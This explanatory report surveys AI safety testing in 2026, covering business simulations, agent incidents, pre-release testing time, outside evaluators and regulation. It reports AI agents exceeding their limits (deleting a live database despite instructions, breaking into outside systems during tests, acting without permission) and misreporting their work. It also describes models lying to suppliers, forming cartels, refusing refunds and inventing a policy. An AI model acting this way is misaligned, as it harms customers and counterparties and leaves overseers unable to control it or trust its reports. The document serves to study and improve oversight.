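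The September results show that the bank balance is a poor guide to conduct. The balances in the table come only from solo games, while the conduct was observed in both kinds of game.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
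| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

GPT-6 Sol made 93% as much as Astra, and a firm choosing on profit and price would pick Sol without learning that it cheats suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5, for instance, was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The second supplier matched the false price, which looks like good purchasing on the balance sheet.

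Claude World quotes end-of-year notes in which Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

However, dishonest agents don't reliably earn more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. (Two equally collusive models would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.) Yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2 and finished last in its Arena games. Opus 4.8 had dropped most of the deceptive behaviour of earlier Claude models, and it also earned less than they did. Developers therefore have to measure profit and conduct separately.

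The test arguably invites misconduct, because the agent is told it will be judged solely on its bank balance and some models detect that nobody real gets hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The same model might treat a real customer better. But real firms set sales targets too, and TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard target and no good way to refer problems to a person may learn to disregard complaints and ethical limits. Repeating the games with an explicit ban on lying and price-fixing would show whether the agents obey it when obeying costs money.

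Evaluators also need to examine what the agents did. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending simulation, says that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and cites benchmarks that trace gains and losses to single actions. Findings about agents' conduct have appeared in the release documents for at least one model. Latent Space's *Reality* notes that Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

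### Losses at ordinary firms

Unlike the owners of Project Vend, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software companies, did not want to see things go wrong. In July 2025 he was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives after he told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. He got the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

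A few months earlier, the support bot of Cursor, another coding tool, had told customers about a nonexistent policy that limited each subscription to one device. A technical fault was logging the customers out, and some said they were cancelling before the company corrected the bot. There is no reliable public estimate of what either incident cost, but a similar mistake at a bank could cost far more.

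Cursor could probably have caught the problem with a short test, by asking the bot a few hundred questions that the company's documents didn't answer and counting how often it made up a policy. The model's developer could test for the general tendency to invent facts, but only Cursor knew what its policies were.

Lemkin's case would have been harder to catch in testing. A tester could give an agent a copy of a database, forbid any changes, and then create an error that might prompt it to make one. That would reveal a common fault within an afternoon. But if the agent ignored the instruction only once in 5,000 sessions, a few hundred tests would almost certainly miss it. Separating the live database from the one the agent could edit would have protected the data whatever the error rate. Replit had built the product, so this was more its job than that of the underlying model's developer.

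A small business cannot be expected to simulate 59 years of trading before it buys an agent. Model developers are best placed to run such long and expensive tests, including ones with dishonest suppliers and planted faults. They should publish the worst result as well as the average, and report misconduct separately from profit.

A firm can still try the agent on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of general ability. A firm relying on the index would have known which models were strongest, but not whether any was good enough for the job.

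The deploying firm also controls the agent's access to money and data. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic did not let Claudius make purchases without checking with a person. But a firm that required approval for every small purchase would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Requiring it only for large payments takes less staff time. If Opus 4.8 had needed approval to spend more than $500, somebody would probably have questioned a $9,000 membership for a vending machine.

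## Testing time, outside checks and the power to stop a release

Safety tests protect people only if the developer has time to run them properly and is willing to hold back a model because of the results. In April 2025, people testing OpenAI's o3 complained that they had only days to test it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's own tests of the model went badly.

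### The complaint about o3

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises the Financial Times (FT) finding that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. The FT's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google and Meta. The plaintiffs in the GPT-4o lawsuits also blame competition for that model's alleged one week of tests.

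Other complaints concerned the quality of the tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which involve training the model further and using custom data and outside experts. According to the FT, OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o on one biological task but no similar result for newer models, so the tests may have understated what the newer models could do.

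OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. Further training after the tests could add an ability or weaken a safeguard.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires tests to include further training, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

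Some of this is convincing, since GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their tests, while o3's could reuse existing ones. City AM also reports a claim that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks. That is hard to reconcile with the four biology tests in o3's system card, unless the claim is that those tests weren't rigorous. But automation doesn't explain why the specially trained versions were missing. If a checkpoint really is nearly identical to the final model, OpenAI could show this with little effort by rerunning some of the tests on the final model.

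### What more time buys

Suppose an evaluator can run and score 1,000 realistic, independent conversations a day. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure within four working days, 20 working days and about six months.

| True failure rate | 4 days | 20 days | 125 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33.0% | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
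| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.8% |

Extending testing from four days to 20 makes a big difference in the middle row and little in the others. A company can also run tests like these on more computers instead of waiting, so OpenAI's point about automation is sound.

Expert review is much harder to speed up. In April 2026 SecureBio had eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Three of its biologists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. They found that some refusals weakened when the request sounded harmless, but they did not systematically test whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. Another two weeks might have answered this. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would not fit into such a short period, because the sessions alone took eight weeks.

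Time also lets a developer fix a fault and test again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that had worked in earlier rounds, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. Repeating the old attacks shows whether the fix worked on the known fault, and the new rounds may show whether a slightly different attack still succeeds. If testers find a fault two days before launch, the company has to postpone, release the model with the fault, or release it with a fix that nobody has tested properly.

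Extra weeks of testing can also settle an uncertain result. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. A model can reach that level by being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after further evaluation, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the definition. The precautions in August were as important as this firmer answer, because OpenAI took them while the result was still uncertain.

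More time doesn't help with a harm that nobody is testing for. OpenAI could have run its existing checks on the flattering ChatGPT update for another month and still not measured flattery. Longer tests of single agents may also miss what agents do together. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says the size of a group of agents can change the outcome. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

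### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to do more complex work in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with less help from people.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

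In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for under £100, but every room costs more. A well-behaved agent reports this and asks what to do. An agent with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might book a £140 room with the user's saved card, then say it had kept to the budget. The false report is arguably worse than the booking, because a user who knew the real price might have cancelled in time.

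Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Perhaps training the model to be persistent also taught it to push past limits that users had set on purpose. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

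OpenAI made the decision itself. Jain explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither Mint nor Rai names the person or committee that decided, or says how often the model failed. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Baronchelli said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

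Baronchelli also asked why an AI agent should be held to a lower standard than a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Every agent fails sometimes, so a company has to decide how often is too often. OpenAI's recent decisions don't make its limit clear. It gave ChatGPT users GPT-5.6 Sol in August despite a statistically significant drop on its self-harm test, and a month later it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra over scope and honesty. There may be good reasons for treating the two results differently, but outsiders can't check them against a rule that OpenAI set beforehand.

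The case is still good evidence that tests before release can stop a commercial launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop a launch it badly needed. GPT-6 Astra was already available, which made it easier to hold back the successor. The series also continued, and Epoch AI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. To show that a later version had really improved, OpenAI would need new tests that it hadn't used in the repair.

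### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators could provide such tests, but they often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

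The version of the model that outside testers receive matters as much as the number of days they have to test it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the biological content filters around the model, but the model still refused so many tasks in one protein-design test that SecureBio could conclude little from it. For the next model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a "railfree" version with its trained refusals removed as well. This version got the highest score so far on a task about evading DNA suppliers' order checks. The version meant for launch refused the task outright, so testing only that version would have missed the ability.

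SecureBio writes that one of the checkpoints "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word. It tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of organisations. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, about the same share as Beam, while the best models refuse over 90%. Such a result is most useful before anyone outside the company has access.

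Whether AI companies pay an evaluator is only a partial guide to its independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no money for others. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, chooses its own methods and discloses who paid. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and some free computing power, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of the people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees, NPR reports.

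An outside evaluator's right to publish limits how much a company can hide. SecureBio publishes its own findings where it considers disclosure appropriate. Developers see its public reports in advance and may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether that materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private. These terms are good, but they are only one group's, and the evaluators NPR interviewed said the field has no standards for what their reports must include.

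Under an arrangement announced in September 2026, evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. This should let them see problems they would miss if they had only a week with a finished model. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. An evaluator that could lose other business by delivering bad news is less independent, even if its staff are honest.

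Completely independent experts are hard to find. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do such checks. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

Public funding would help with financial ties, though not with personal ones. SecureBio is part of a group that won a contract to help the European Commission monitor weapons risks from AI. Over three years it will supply existing biology tests, develop new ones and compare models with human experts. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guide, meant to support outside evaluators, in July 2026.

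Companies still mostly decide when to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several leading developers, says third-party assessments should support a company's own tests "where appropriate". An evaluator can publish a warning but can't make the company delay a launch, a point Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She says outside testers need other support, including channels for reporting failed tests to people outside the company and a requirement to fix the problems the tests find.

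### Tests that did harm themselves

A test with the safeguards off can hurt people if it reaches real systems. In July 2026, after a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models were running without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test the same month.

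The organisations in these cases were harmed before any decision about release. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. He also thought that published evaluations may not have represented how the companies used their models. Developers therefore need some checks before they start the more dangerous tests, and a law that applies only when a model reaches the public will come too late to prevent incidents like these.

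### How many releases come with published results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety results from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Reuters story in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the results:

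| Public record | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases include these nine, so results for the other 22 appeared only after launch. Late results still help people decide whether to keep using a model.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a number or a substantial finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested its model. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that 741 of the models were for products and 116 for research. It also says that a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes, so a developer that released a model in six sizes and published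 a thorough report on only the largest would score one out of six. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

A company may also have run tests even when a result is missing. Yu explains in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that rules issued in 2023 require developers to undergo security evaluations and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before a public release. Many of these models must therefore have undergone some test that SemiAnalysis could not see. But the rules Yu describes are largely about political content, and passing such a test is little evidence of how a model responds to a suicidal user or a request for help with a weapon.

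Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that China's national AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represented the country in international discussions. In its early form, as of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, though its role may have changed since.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This narrower finding is more worrying than the 3.6% figure, which includes many minor releases.

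SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches. A fair comparison of the two countries would apply the same definition to every American release, including small models and minor updates. The American companies would probably do better, but by less than their best-known system cards suggest. Even a high count would show only that results exist. The STREAM standard tries to measure whether readers can judge them.

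### Which rules require testing

Some governments now require developers to test their most powerful models or publish information about their risks.

| Rule | Main duty for the largest developers | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including with adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | January 2026 |
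| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026, voluntary |

The EU's law is the strictest of these. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties in the table with fines since August 2026. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the clearest legal power to stop a release in any of the four. However, NPR notes that the Act only recommends outside evaluators.

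California's law relies on publicity and sets no test score that would block a release. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. Because the duty begins at release, a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra can leave less on the public record than one the company considered safe enough to launch. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) is the source for the starting date of New York's law.

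NPR reported at the end of September that no law required third-party evaluation. Illinois's SB 315, which concerns audits of frontier developers, may be an exception, depending on its final terms and effective date.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its promise of an independent auditor goes further than some of the laws, but the accord sets no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord may still be useful if auditors publish their findings, because customers and state attorneys general could then hold a company to its public claims.

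The FRONTIER Act, a stronger measure that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. OpenAI supports it, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not apply to a small company that builds a companion app or a shop agent on someone else's model.

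The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline on 19 November of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. The change matters for testing because, under the original wording, a weak federal audit rule could have blocked a strong state one.

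The technology industry objects that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that conflicting requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. That is a good argument for common definitions and test reports that every state accepts, but a less persuasive one for stopping states from acting before Congress does. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

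In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, while Trump remained president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may move faster.
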